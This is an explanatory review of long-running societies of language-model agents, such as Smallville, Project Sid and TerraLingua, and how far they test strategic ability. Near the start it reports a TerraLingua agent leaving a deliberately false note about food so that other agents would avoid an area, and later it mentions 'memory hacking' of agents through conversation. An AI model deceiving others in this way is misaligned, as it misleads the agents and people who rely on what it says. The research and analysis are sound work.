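# Persistent societies of language-model agents as tests of strategic ability

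## What makes an agent society a test of strategy

Since 2023, researchers have put groups of language-model agents into shared worlds that run for days, weeks or months. The worlds include a simulated town, Minecraft servers, a grid on which agents can starve, and a group chat whose members each have a real computer. Most of their builders wanted to study something other than strategy, such as believable social behaviour or the growth of a culture. But agents that share a world for long enough interfere with each other, and some of what they do then looks strategic.

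In the TerraLingua grid world, agents must find food to stay alive, and they can leave written notes on the ground for others to read. In a note called FoodWarning1, one agent warned that food was sparse in the south and suggested other routes. According to its logged reasoning, the agent wrote the note "to mislead others into thinking the south is sparse" and hoped this would leave it a clear path. *TerraLingua* (2026), a paper from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, presents the episode as strategic deception.

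The note and the reasoning show a plan, but not whether it was good strategy. To judge that, a test has to establish whether anyone turned back, whether the author ate more as a result, and whether an agent that went south anyway and found food trusted the author less afterwards. It also needs more than a single note by a single agent, which could be a fluke.

### Agents, scaffolds and memory

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. It observes a situation, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The software around the model, which supplies its prompts, tools and memory, is the scaffold. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes this loop in the AI Village, the project with the group chat and real computers. At the start of a session, the scaffold gives the agent a prompt containing its identity, tools and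 goal, recent chat messages from others, and the contents of its memory file. The agent reasons and takes one action, such as a click or a chat message, and then the loop repeats.

All of this has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process in one step. Many current models have windows of a few hundred thousand tokens (word pieces), and some reach about a million. An agent that works for weeks produces far more than that. Designers therefore add a memory store, which keeps text outside the context window so that the scaffold or the agent can retrieve passages from it.

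Agent societies store memories in very different ways. In the AI Village, an agent takes up to about 40 actions per session and then adds notes to its memory file, which it must rewrite if the file has grown too long (staff message in AI Digest, *Improve your memory!*, 2026). *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent in a simulated town three stores: an automatic record of events that the agent can search, a diary that it writes itself, and a file on its relationship with each of the other agents.

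A persistent society is a group of agents in a shared world whose state, including past actions and relationships, carries over from one session or day to the next. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar concept, the agentic substrate. An agentic substrate also has a shared, persistent environment, but each agent in it must also have a memory that outlasts any single context window, access to a common pool of tools that the agents can extend, and the freedom to act unprompted or to ignore a prompt.

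Where a record of the past is stored matters less for strategy. TerraLingua's agents carry a private memory of at most 250 tokens (under 200 words) from one step to the next. But FoodWarning1 can stay on the ground after its author has left and forgotten it, and can keep misleading whoever reads it.

### Matrix games, task teams and simulated people

Much of the theory of cooperation comes from repeated matrix games. In a matrix game, two players each choose a move at the same time, and a table gives each player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example, two cooperators might get 3 points each and two defectors 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, yet both score lower if both defect than if both cooperate. A situation with this structure, whether it involves two agents or hundreds, is called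 a social dilemma.

Repeating the game can make defection unprofitable. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A player who defects first gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). If δ is the chance that another round follows, the expected later loss is 2δ/(1 − δ), so defecting is profitable only when δ is below one half.

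A repeated game tests one strategic skill, but only the players' knowledge of what happened carries over between rounds. The payoff table stays the same, and a player who has just lost 0–5 enters the next round as strong as before. In a persistent society, the loss also carries over. A TerraLingua agent that loses energy to a thief has less to live on while it looks for food, and it dies if its energy reaches zero. Game theorists call a game whose situation changes with play a stochastic game. A persistent society is a very large stochastic game whose payoffs nobody has written down.

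A team of agents that divides one task can also be a persistent society. One agent plans, another writes code, another checks it, and they may share files and notes for weeks. But they have no reason to work against each other, since they succeed or fail together. The AI Village is close to this much of the time, because its staff often give every agent the same goal. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* also describes competitions the staff set, including a chess tournament and a contest between merchandise shops.

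Simulations of human behaviour look the most like agent societies, but their purpose is the most different. Najarro and colleagues explain that computational social scientists typically start from data on a human social process, such as polarisation, and use a collective of models to reproduce or explain it. These simulations are meant to match human behaviour, so one in which shoppers accept bad deals as often as real shoppers do has worked, even though its shoppers are poor strategists. Smallville, the simulated town of 2023, leans towards this purpose because its builders wanted believable, human-like interaction. An agent can forget a promise or miss an opportunity and still be believable, so these lapses need not count against the design.

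### Five conditions for a test

Strategic competence is an agent's ability to achieve its goals over time while other agents, whose goals may conflict with its own, adapt to its actions. Any world meant to test this ability must therefore meet five requirements.

The agents' aims must partly conflict, so that they have reason both to bargain with each other and to outmanoeuvre each other. In Emergence World, agents need credits to recharge their energy, and they earn credits by pitching their recent achievements to the other agents, who vote on who deserves a grant. Each agent therefore competes with the others for credits while also needing their votes.

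The definition involves reaching aims over time, so what an agent gains or loses today must change what it can do tomorrow. Otherwise, patience and reputation would be useless. Death is the most severe loss, but it may not be the most informative, since a dead agent can't show whether it learned from its mistake.

For an agent society to test strategy, opponents must adapt. Beating a player who always chooses rock takes no skill at reading people. It is easy to overestimate how much language-model agents adapt, because the model's parameters typically stay frozen during a run. An agent can adapt only through its context window, its memory store or some change in the world around it. A resident robbed on Monday can retaliate against the thief on Tuesday only if it still has access to some record or sign of the robbery.

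A test of strategy also needs a way to compare outcomes, which requires knowing what the agents were trying to achieve and which of them came closer to it. Emergence World's prompt tells residents that their ultimate goal is to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment". Two agents that lived in opposite ways could both claim to have done that. TerraLingua's main set-up deliberately gives agents only minimal guidance, so an agent that starves while writing notes may be a bad strategist or may have cared more about the notes than about surviving. Survival, energy or credits can measure success only to the extent that the agents wanted them.

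A score for the whole society doesn't measure an individual agent's strategic ability either. Akkil and colleagues rate each town on eleven indicators of how it fared, such as how many residents are alive at the end and how they split their votes. But a resident of a thriving town may be a poor strategist whom the others keep alive.

Finally, runs must be repeatable, because an ability shows up more than once. A run is one execution of a world from its starting state to its end. It gives one observation of a society, however many agents it contains, because agents that trade with and rob each other are not independent trials.

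Najarro and colleagues want experiments standardised enough to compare runs across laboratories, and results that hold when incidental details of the implementation change. For FoodWarning1, that would mean restarting the same situation many times, with the food and the neighbours reshuffled, and checking whether agents that lie end up eating more than agents that don't. TerraLingua allows this in principle, and its researchers used five random seeds for each experimental condition. Nobody can rerun the AI Village's history. Tekofsky calls it an existence proof, not a controlled experiment, and warns that other runs might have gone quite differently.

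### Board games and open worlds

Chess easily meets three of the conditions. Its outcomes are comparable because each game has a clear result, its opponents adapt because they respond to every move, and its runs are repeatable because anyone can set up the starting position again. Results from many games also place players on a single rating scale, which none of the main agent societies has. Under the Elo system, a player rated A has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) per game against a player rated B, with a draw counting as half a point. A player with a 200-point lead therefore has an expected score of about 0.76.

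Chess has no partial conflict, because one player's gain is always the other's loss, and its stakes end with the game. Some board games do have partial conflict. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances over a map of Europe, and a player who lies early can lose an ally later. But the rulebook lists every order a player can give, the map never grows, and the game stops when someone controls enough of it. Promises lose value as the end approaches, and the next game starts with a clean board.

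An open world gives agents more room to invent strategies than a game does. TerraLingua has no action for lying, but agents can create notes containing any text, and one agent worked out how a false note might be useful. Emergence World allows even more. With a 70 per cent vote, its residents can amend their constitution, register tools they have written, or permanently remove another resident. This is closer to strategy outside games, where much of the skill lies in finding options that nobody listed.

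An open world makes runs harder to compare and repeat. It has no winner, and every added freedom gives two runs another way to diverge for reasons unrelated to skill. Akkil and colleagues connect their towns to live weather, news and the internet, and accept that this takes the environment partly out of the experimenter's control. Researchers can switch those feeds off when they want identical conditions.

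### The main worlds

Five worlds have drawn most of the attention. Some have a single-model population, in which every agent runs on the same underlying model, whatever name or personality its prompt assigns. Others have a mixed population, in which agents run on different models. The durations for Smallville and Project Sid, the Minecraft society, come from Akkil and colleagues' comparison.

| World | Year | Agents | Duration | Models | Memory | What an agent can lose |
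|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | 2023 | 25 | 1–7 simulated days | One model | Searchable stream of memories, with written reflections | Nothing lasting |
| Project Sid | 2024 | Up to hundreds | 4 hours (12 in-game days) | One vendor | Short-term and long-term stores | Minecraft goods |
| AI Village | 2025 onwards | 4 at first, 27 in 2026 | Months, in goals of up to several weeks | Mixed | Notes that the agent writes and condenses | Its place, if staff retire it; its memory survives |
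| TerraLingua | 2026 | 20 at the start | Up to 3,000 steps | One model | Private note of up to 250 tokens, plus notes left in the world | Energy, life |
| Emergence World | 2026 | 10 per town | 15 days | Four single-model towns, one mixed | Event record, diary, relationship file | Credits, energy, life |

The last column shows the clearest change since 2023. *TerraLingua* claims that agents in earlier simulated societies faced neither mortality nor lasting consequences. This is a fair description of Smallville but slightly overstated as a general claim, because the paper's own survey of earlier work includes a model with resource gathering and death.

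The durations of these societies are hard to compare. Emergence World describes its 15 days as real time in one place and simulated time in another. TerraLingua can run for 3,000 steps, but no agent in it can live for more than 100, so all twenty founders are dead by step 100 and a full run spans at least thirty successive lifetimes. The AI Village has kept single instances of some models running for months, each with one accumulating memory. If strategy means reaching one's aims over time, the relevant duration is how long each agent operates, which can be much shorter than the society's run.

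## Memory and the spread of news in Smallville

The best-known run of Smallville lasted only two simulated days, but each of its 25 agents accumulated more experiences than its language model could process at once. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) handles this with a scaffold that selects a few memories for each decision. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, wanted believable characters for games and similar applications. They compared their agents to animated Disney characters and said they were not claiming genuine agency for them.

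All the agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The researchers wrote one paragraph about each agent, and the scaffold split it at the semicolons and stored each phrase as one of the agent's first memories. John Lin's first memories included that he ran a pharmacy, loved his family and had known the couple next door for a few years.

### The memory stream and the retrieval score

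Everything an agent perceives goes into its memory stream, a list of plain sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty". Each entry records when it was created and when the scaffold last retrieved it. When the agent has to decide or say something, the scaffold scores the entries against the current situation and puts as many of the top-scoring ones into the prompt as will fit. Summarising the whole stream worked less well. When the cafe owner Isabella Rodriguez was asked what she was passionate about, she gave a bland answer from a summary and a more specific one from retrieved memories.

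The score has three parts:

- Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the memory is created. Cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
- Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the query. The model turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding), and texts with related meanings get similar lists and a higher similarity.

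The scaffold then rescales each part with (x − min)/(max − min), so that the lowest value among the candidate memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The final score is a weighted sum:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

Suppose an agent has three memories and room in its prompt for only one. It is noon on 14 February, and a neighbour asks whether anything is happening tonight. The memories, ratings and similarities below are invented.

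| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency (raw → scaled) | Importance (raw → scaled) | Relevance (raw → scaled) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella invited me to a party at the cafe | 24 | 0.887 → 0 | 6 → 0.8 | 0.85 → 1 | 1.80 |
| Sam is running for mayor | 10 | 0.951 → 0.59 | 7 → 1 | 0.45 → 0.27 | 1.87 |
| I wiped down the counter | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.30 → 0 | 1.00 |

The mayoral news scores slightly higher, so the agent talks about the election and doesn't mention a party it was invited to. The raw recency values hardly differ, but rescaling stretches them to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling also makes the exact decay rate fairly unimportant in a two-day run. If the oldest memory is 48 hours old and the newest has just formed, a 24-hour-old memory gets a scaled recency of 0.47 with a decay rate of 0.995 and 0.44 with 0.99.

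A memory's recency is measured from the last time the agent retrieved it. If the agent had retrieved the invitation an hour ago, the invitation would score 2.80 and the election 1.27. Memories that an agent retrieves often therefore stay easy to recall, while others become harder to recall.

The equal weights are a design choice, and later builders have chosen differently. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the formula for agents that write software, with weights of 0.5 for recency, 2 for importance and 3 for relevance. With those weights, the invitation would rank first in the example, by about 4.6 to 3.1. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of a toolkit for agent-based simulation, keeps the rescaling and the 0.995 decay factor but doesn't yet implement relevance. On recency and importance alone, the invitation would rank last.

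### Reflection and planning

An agent can't infer much from raw observations alone. The researchers asked Klaus Mueller, a student, whom he would most like to spend an hour with. With only observations to draw on, he chose Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour he ran into most often but barely talked to. When he also had reflections, he chose Maria Lopez, who shared his interest in research.

The scaffold triggers a reflection when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which in practice happened two or three times a day. The model reads the agent's 100 latest memories and proposes three questions about them. The scaffold retrieves memories for each question, and the model draws conclusions from them, citing the entries it used. These conclusions go back into the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them.

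Planning keeps behaviour consistent over hours. Without it, Klaus would have lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one. The model first drafts the day in five to eight chunks, then breaks these into hour-long blocks and finally into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. At each step, the scaffold prompts the model to decide whether the agent should react to what it has just seen. If so, the model rewrites the rest of the plan.

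An agent can react by starting a conversation. The model writes each line from the dialogue so far and the speaker's memories of the other agent. News spreads through Smallville because both agents store what they heard and can retrieve it later when talking to a third.

### Two days in the town

At the start, only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew that she intended to hold a Valentine's party at her cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February. The researchers had put these facts into the two agents' memories. They had also given Maria a crush on Klaus.

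They scripted nothing that followed. Isabella invited friends and customers as she met them, spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating, and got Maria to help. Maria asked Klaus to come with her. The invitations and the arrivals at the right time and place are the unseeded part of the result, though the seed made them easier. A cafe owner meets a lot of people, and the language model already knew that parties need guests and decorations. (Separating what the prompts supply from what the agents add is a problem in every agent society.)

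After two days, the researchers interviewed all 25 agents. Thirteen knew about the party and eight knew about the candidacy, including Isabella and Sam. For every agent that said it knew, the researchers found the conversation in which it had heard the news.

An answer of "no" is harder to interpret. In one interview, Rajiv Patel said he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom Moreno wasn't sure there was a party, but he remembered planning to discuss the election with Isabella there. The counts therefore include only agents that could retrieve the news when asked, and more may have heard it.

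Five of the twelve invited agents came to the party. Of the seven that stayed away, three said they had other commitments. The other four told the interviewers they were interested in the party but hadn't planned to go on the day.

The agents also got to know each other. Park and colleagues counted a pair as connected if each agent knew of the other. The network density, which is the share of the 300 possible pairs that were connected, rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs to 222. Knowing of someone is a weak test of a relationship, but only 6 of the agents' 453 answers about other agents (1.3 per cent) were hallucinated.

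The agents also embellished what they knew. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko Yamamoto said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the 18th-century economist of the same name.

None of this put the agents' interests in conflict. Agents lost nothing by passing on an invitation, gained nothing by keeping the party secret, and were no worse off afterwards if they forgot to go. The election could have created some rivalry. When a user, posing as John Lin's "inner voice", told him to run against Sam, John entered the race and told his family. But the researchers measured how many agents had heard of Sam's candidacy, which is weak evidence of whether Sam was good at winning votes.

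The agents were also too agreeable to make good opponents. Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party, and she rarely said no, even though these ideas didn't fit her character. Later she said she was very interested in English literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the agents were so agreeable because of instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

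They also warn of "memory hacking", in which someone uses conversation to convince an agent that something happened when it didn't. Nobody in Smallville had a reason to try this, but agents with opposed aims clearly would.

### Believability as a measure

Park and colleagues tested the scaffold with an ablation study, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They asked the agents about themselves, their memories, plans, reactions to surprises and reflections. The agents answered using the full scaffold and three reduced versions of it. A human crowdworker who had watched a replay of the agent's life also wrote answers in its voice.

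The judges were 100 people recruited online. Each watched a replay of one agent's life and then ranked the five answers to each of five questions from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a rating system related to chess's Elo.

| Who answered | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
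| Human crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No access to the memory stream | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without memory. The paper reports a gap of eight standard deviations between the top and bottom rows. A TrueSkill standard deviation expresses uncertainty about a rating and shrinks as comparisons accumulate, so the figure doesn't measure how much individual answers varied. With TrueSkill's usual default settings, these ratings would mean that the full scaffold beats the version without memory about 93 per cent of the time and the version without reflection about 69 per cent of the time.

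Beating the crowdworkers isn't a strong result either. Park and colleagues used them as a benchmark of basic competence, not of the best that people can do, and had to replace four sets of answers that didn't meet even that standard.

A bigger limitation for studying agent societies is that all four versions answered from the same two days of memories, which the agents had accumulated with the full scaffold. The researchers did this because separate simulations would have diverged and made the answers hard to compare. That was sensible for ranking answers, but it meant they never compared whole towns with and without reflection or planning, so the ablation can't show whether either one helped the news spread or brought guests to the party.

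Believability is a reasonable target for game characters. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) accepts it as a pragmatic standard for human-computer interaction, but argues that plausible behaviour does not prove that the underlying mechanism is faithful, so a believable simulation can fail when conditions change. Many later simulations still relied on believability. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 of them and found that 15 had no validation beyond subjective judgement. In the worst cases, researchers asked a language model how believable its own output was.

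*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) identifies the related mistake of treating a convincing agent as evidence that the whole simulation is sound. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) still describes validation methods for these simulations as nascent.

The four agents that said they liked the idea of a party never turned up. This doesn't make them less believable, but they failed to act on their stated interest.

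### Reruns and disputes

The original counts came from one run with a 2023 model, so they are best treated as a historical result. Later runs produced similar but varied counts. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024) ran a cheaper version of the scaffold several times. In those runs, 4 to 12 agents heard about the candidacy and 12 to 17 heard about the party.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Infected Smallville*, reran the town three times under ordinary conditions with a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini. In these runs 13, 12 and 13 agents knew about the party, and 8, 6 and 8 attended. These results are close to the original, but the runs aren't an exact replication, because Choi and colleagues first repaired the scaffold. In the original, the model had to answer yes or no on whether to start a conversation, and small changes in the prompt could flip the answer, which is a serious weakness in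 a town where news travels by conversation. Choi and colleagues replaced the yes or no with a probability.

The researchers also changed how the agents answered interviews, because the original method often left out critical information. Newer models could read up to 1,000 raw memories at once, so the interviews no longer needed a summary. To count how many agents knew about the party, they inspected the agents' memories directly.

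Much simpler agents may be enough to produce similar numbers. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) asked another language model, DeepSeek, whether agents would pass on the invitation and whether they would attend. He fitted two simple probability rules to the answers and ran them on a network of 25 agents. When each agent had about six acquaintances, an average of 11.4 agents heard the news and 4.5 attended, compared with 13 and 5 in the original. His simulation included no reflection or planning, only a record of who had heard the news.

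The match is loose because Itkin didn't have Smallville's actual network and had to assume one. The news reached about 7 agents when each had four acquaintances, about 19 when each had ten, and all 25 when everyone could talk to everyone. This sensitivity suggests that Smallville's figure of 13 depends heavily on who meets whom, so it shouldn't be read as a score for the agents' social skill.

A study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) found that generative agents spread little information or misinformation unless deliberately encouraged to. It also found "contextual eavesdropping", in which the simulation software accidentally leaked private information to an agent. Such a leak could make news appear to spread when no agent had passed it on. Park and colleagues checked for the original conversations, which makes this error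 less likely in their counts.

In three further runs, Choi and colleagues gave the agents a reason to skip the party by having them read a newspaper article about swine flu the night before. On average 10.7 agents still knew about the party, but only 1.3 came to the cafe, and in two of the runs Isabella postponed the event. When the article was about diabetes, 13 agents knew and 7 came. So the agents could weigh an invitation against a reason to decline it, which the original run hardly tested. However, the planning prompt in the flu runs helped them by adding that a few neighbours had seemed unwell lately and asking the model to consider how the news might change the agent's day.

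*Lyfe Agents* (2023) came closer to a contest. At a simulated activity fair with eight agents, Lorenzo wanted to start an anime club and Julian a soccer club. Both were recruiting from the same six agents, so each had a reason to out-persuade the other, which Isabella never had. The agents began with fairly firm preferences, many of which softened as they talked.

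## Division of labour and collective rules in Project Sid

Four of the people who built Lyfe Agents went on to run far larger groups of agents at Altera, a Californian start-up led by the neuroscientist Robert Yang. They used Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, make tools and build in a world of blocks. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes groups of 10 to more than 1,000 agents. The agents ran mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so these were close to single-model populations. The researchers wanted to know whether such groups would divide up work, follow and change laws, and pass on culture.

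### Why groups of agents stall

Large groups of agents had so far failed to make progress over long periods, and Ahn and colleagues attributed much of this to hallucination. In their example, someone asks an agent in a virtual town what it is eating, and it answers "a bagel" although it has no food. The answer goes into later prompts, so the agent wrongly concludes that it no longer needs to find food.

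Even a small error rate compounds over many calls to the model. If each call has a probability ε of introducing a false belief, and the errors are independent, an agent completes n calls without a false belief with probability (1 − ε)^n. At an illustrative error rate of 1 per cent, this probability is about 37 per cent after 100 calls and below 1 per cent after 500. Some of Altera's agents reconsidered a goal every 5 to 10 seconds, which alone requires at least 120 calls in 20 minutes.

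False beliefs also spread within a group. Suppose one part of Abby's scaffold writes her chat messages and another picks her actions. Bob asks her for a pickaxe. The chat part writes "Sure thing!" but the action part sends her off to explore, and Bob then tries to mine because he believes he has the pickaxe. Ahn and colleagues use "coherence" to mean agreement between an agent's outputs, such as its speech and actions. Generating both in a single call would fix Abby's mismatch, but they argue that this doesn't scale to an agent that must also control its gaze, face and limbs.

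### How PIANO works

Altera's answer was a scaffold called PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration). It runs ten modules at once, including ones for memory, goals, social awareness, talking and carrying out skills. The modules read from and write to a shared record, the Agent State, but each runs at its own speed. A small, fast neural network can handle reflexes while a language model is still generating a goal, so an agent under attack can react before its planning finishes.

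Running modules in parallel makes Abby's problem worse, since more parts can now disagree. PIANO therefore leaves all deliberate decisions to one module, the Cognitive Controller. Bob's request would go through it roughly like this:

1. Bob's message enters the Agent State, alongside everything else Abby has perceived or remembered.
2. An information bottleneck passes only a selection to the controller, such as the request, Abby's opinion of Bob and what she is carrying.
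3. The controller makes one high-level decision, for example to give Bob the pickaxe.
4. PIANO broadcasts the decision to the other modules. The skill module turns it into game actions, and the talking module writes a reply conditioned on it.

The bottleneck also lets the designers shape behaviour. Ahn and colleagues note that always letting social information through can make agents highly sociable. Yang told Mitchell (2025), in *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, how the agents get bored. A number rises over time and falls whenever a language model classifies an event as interesting. When the number crosses a threshold, the controller receives the message "You feel bored". This timer may therefore be the reason an agent stops what it is doing and looks for company.

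None of the paper's experiments tests the Cognitive Controller. The "baseline" agents lose most of their modules but keep the controller, along with memory and skill execution, and the other ablations also leave it in place. Ahn and colleagues also don't report how often agents' words and actions agreed. The case for the bottleneck rests on the reasoning behind it and on Yang's account of players who were delighted when an agent promised them something and then handed it over.

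### Items, likes and dislikes

To test agents individually, the researchers placed 25 of them too far apart to interact, with empty inventories, and told them to explore and gather items. After 30 minutes, the agents had an average of 17 distinct items. Some had fewer than 5, while the best had 30 to 40, which Ahn and colleagues compare to a human player with some experience. Much of the variation came from where the agents started, since some had to find their way out of a cave first. The action awareness module compares an action's expected result with its actual result. Agents without it collected fewer items, which fits the diagnosis of compounding hallucinations.

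In a longer test, 49 agents ran for four hours. The number of different items obtained by at least one agent levelled off at about 320, a third of the roughly 1,000 in the game. Ahn and colleagues say they kept the conditions of the 25-agent test, so the figure seems to reflect 49 agents searching from different starting points without cooperating.

In the first, small-scale social test, a chef had a limited supply of food to hand out to four hungry characters, who liked him to different degrees. Over six runs, he gave the most to those he thought valued him. He was using a social judgement to allocate a scarce resource, which went beyond anything the Smallville agents had to do. A hungry character could exploit this by flattering him, but the researchers didn't test whether the characters would learn to do so or whether the chef would notice.

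They then let 50 agents with distinct personalities live together for over four hours. They compared each agent's "true" likeability, which a language model rated from its personality description, with how much the other agents liked it. Among agents on whom at least five others had an opinion, the fitted lines on a 0–10 scale were:

- with the social modules, perceived likeability = 4.33 + 0.37 × true likeability
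- without them, perceived likeability = 4.30 + 0.16 × true likeability

Agents with the social modules would rate an agent whose true likeability is 9 at about 7.7, and one whose true likeability is 2 at about 5.1. Agents without the modules would rate them at about 5.7 and 4.6. Ahn and colleagues conclude that accurate judgement depends on the social modules, which slightly overstates the result. The correlation was 0.81 with the modules and still 0.62 without them, so agents without the modules ranked each other fairly well, but their ratings were closer together.

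Perceptions became more accurate when more agents contributed to them. Ahn and colleagues suggest gossip or simple averaging as the reason but don't settle which it was. The difference matters for strategy because cheating one neighbour can turn the others against the cheat if agents gossip, but loses only that neighbour's goodwill if their opinions are separate and merely average out.

### Who becomes a farmer

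In the experiments on division of labour, 30 agents spent 20 minutes in the same village. They had identical personalities and a common goal of surviving and creating an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the scaffold gave each agent a summary of what the others were doing and prompted it to decide whether to change its subgoal. Afterwards, GPT-4o read each agent's subgoals in sets of five and inferred a role from each set. It identified farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most agents kept the same role for long stretches. Scouts and strategists appeared when the researchers changed the common goal to a military society, and curators and collectors appeared when they changed it to an artistic village.

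Ahn and colleagues measured the variety of roles by their entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of agents in role i. The entropy is 0 bits for a village of 30 farmers and about 2.6 bits if the 30 agents are split evenly among six roles. Without the social awareness module, agents took on more similar roles and didn't stick to them.

The prompts account for a good part of this result. The subgoal prompt told agents to keep their subgoal unless they had none or had already accomplished it, and a subgoal like ensuring a stable food supply is never finished. It also told them that they couldn't build and mustn't choose to be builders. Their starting memories listed farmland, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ore, all of which suggest jobs. Even the shared personality helped, because it described an agent that prefers to work alone and lets others know what it is doing.

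The published prompts contain no instruction to avoid work that another agent is already doing. The agents seem to have started doing this on their own, and the ablation supports this, since agents without profiles of their neighbours failed to spread out across different tasks. If those agents still had the instruction to keep their subgoals, it alone wasn't enough to give them stable roles.

The role labels are loose. The paper's example of an engineer is an agent that keeps planning an automated farm, and Ahn and colleagues concede that it could equally count as a farmer. They do show that behaviour matched the labels, with farmers gathering seeds, artists picking flowers and guards crafting fences. But they scaled the action counts within and across roles to correct for very common and very rare actions, so the results don't show how much of its time an agent spent on its speciality.

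It is also unclear whether specialising helped the village. A division of labour is useful when specialists exchange what they produce, such as a farmer's food for a miner's tools. Ahn and colleagues report no exchange between specialists, and they don't say whether villages with more varied roles had more food or fewer deaths. The agents also had no private interest in leaving the dull jobs to others.

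### Taxes without police

The tax experiment comes closer to a social dilemma. Its 25 citizens lived under a constitution that required them to put 20 per cent of their inventory into a community chest. Every two minutes they received a signal and had 20 seconds to pay. The researchers left out police, so an agent could have kept everything.

Three more agents were influencers. In some runs, the researchers' prompts told them that 20 per cent was far too high, that the rate should be around 5–10 per cent, and that they should talk the others round. In other runs, the influencers' prompts said that taxation was vital and that the rate should be at least 25 per cent. One further agent, the election manager, stayed away from the village and handled the law:

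- After 5 minutes, the citizens and influencers gave their opinions of the constitution.
- After 6 minutes, the election manager drafted amendments from these opinions.
- After 7 minutes, the citizens voted.
- After 10 minutes, everyone received the amended constitution, and five more tax collections followed.

Before the tax rate changed, citizens paid about 20 per cent whichever side was campaigning. In one anti-tax run, the amended rate was 5–10 per cent and average payments fell to 9 per cent. The researchers ran each condition four times, along with two controls.

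| Condition | Payments with pro-tax influencers | Payments with anti-tax influencers |
|---|---|---|
| Full agents, constitution can change | Rose | Fell |
| Full agents, constitution frozen | Stayed the same | Stayed the same |
| Reduced agents, constitution can change | Rose | Rose |

The control with a frozen constitution is the most informative. Its citizens were exposed to the same campaign but kept paying the old rate, so the influencers affected payments by changing the law, not by persuading individuals to evade payment. Yang told Mitchell that the agents' obedience comes from the language model's common sense that laws should be followed. The control with reduced agents is harder to learn from because those agents lacked the social, goal and grounding modules all at once, and the absence of any one of them could explain the result.

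The influencers' success is less impressive than it looks. The new rate of 5–10 per cent is exactly the range that the researchers had written into the anti-tax prompts. The influencers' own opinions also went straight to the election manager, which was prompted to produce amendments that reflected all opinions, so they could get a tax cut onto the ballot without persuading anyone. They still needed the citizens' votes, and Ahn and colleagues report that the citizens' feedback and votes moved towards the influencers' side.

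The agents' tax payments are weak evidence that they would cooperate in a social dilemma, where cooperating means giving up something useful. The paper doesn't describe how the community used the tax, if it did, so it isn't clear that anyone would have been worse off if others had cheated. Nor does it describe what citizens could have gained by keeping their goods.

### Priests of the Flying Spaghetti Monster

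The largest run that Ahn and colleagues analysed had 500 agents, spread over six towns and the countryside between them, and lasted two and a half hours. They also tried more than 1,000 agents, but this overloaded the Minecraft server and some agents stopped responding at times.

Twenty agents in the town of Meadowbrook were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships the Flying Spaghetti Monster. An example prompt describes a priest as determined to spread his faith to as many people as possible and talented at tying it to their interests. The researchers therefore prompted the preaching, but they did not determine in advance whether other agents would adopt the religion and spread it further.

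An agent counted as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it had said "pasta" or "spaghetti". An agent that said it didn't believe in the Spaghetti Monster would therefore count as a direct convert. Agents could move up a level but never down, so one that abandoned the religion would still be counted. Both groups were still growing after two hours, and the religion reached other towns as priests and converts travelled. These counts measure how far a few words spread but, unlike the attendance at Isabella's party in Smallville, not whether agents acted on what they heard.

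The researchers also looked for ideas that nobody had planted. They had a language model summarise the agents' goals into themes, then tracked these "memes" in each town. Agents in Woodhaven often talked about the environment, and pranks were popular in Clearwater. Rural agents produced fewer memes per head, which Ahn and colleagues take as a sign that culture needs a certain density of people. These results come from one run with no ablation, and each town started with just 33 agents, so differences between towns may simply reflect the personalities of the agents placed there. The list of memes also includes "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", which the language model itself described as an error pattern, so agents that get stuck in the same way can look as if they share a culture.

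### Markets and bribes in the publicity

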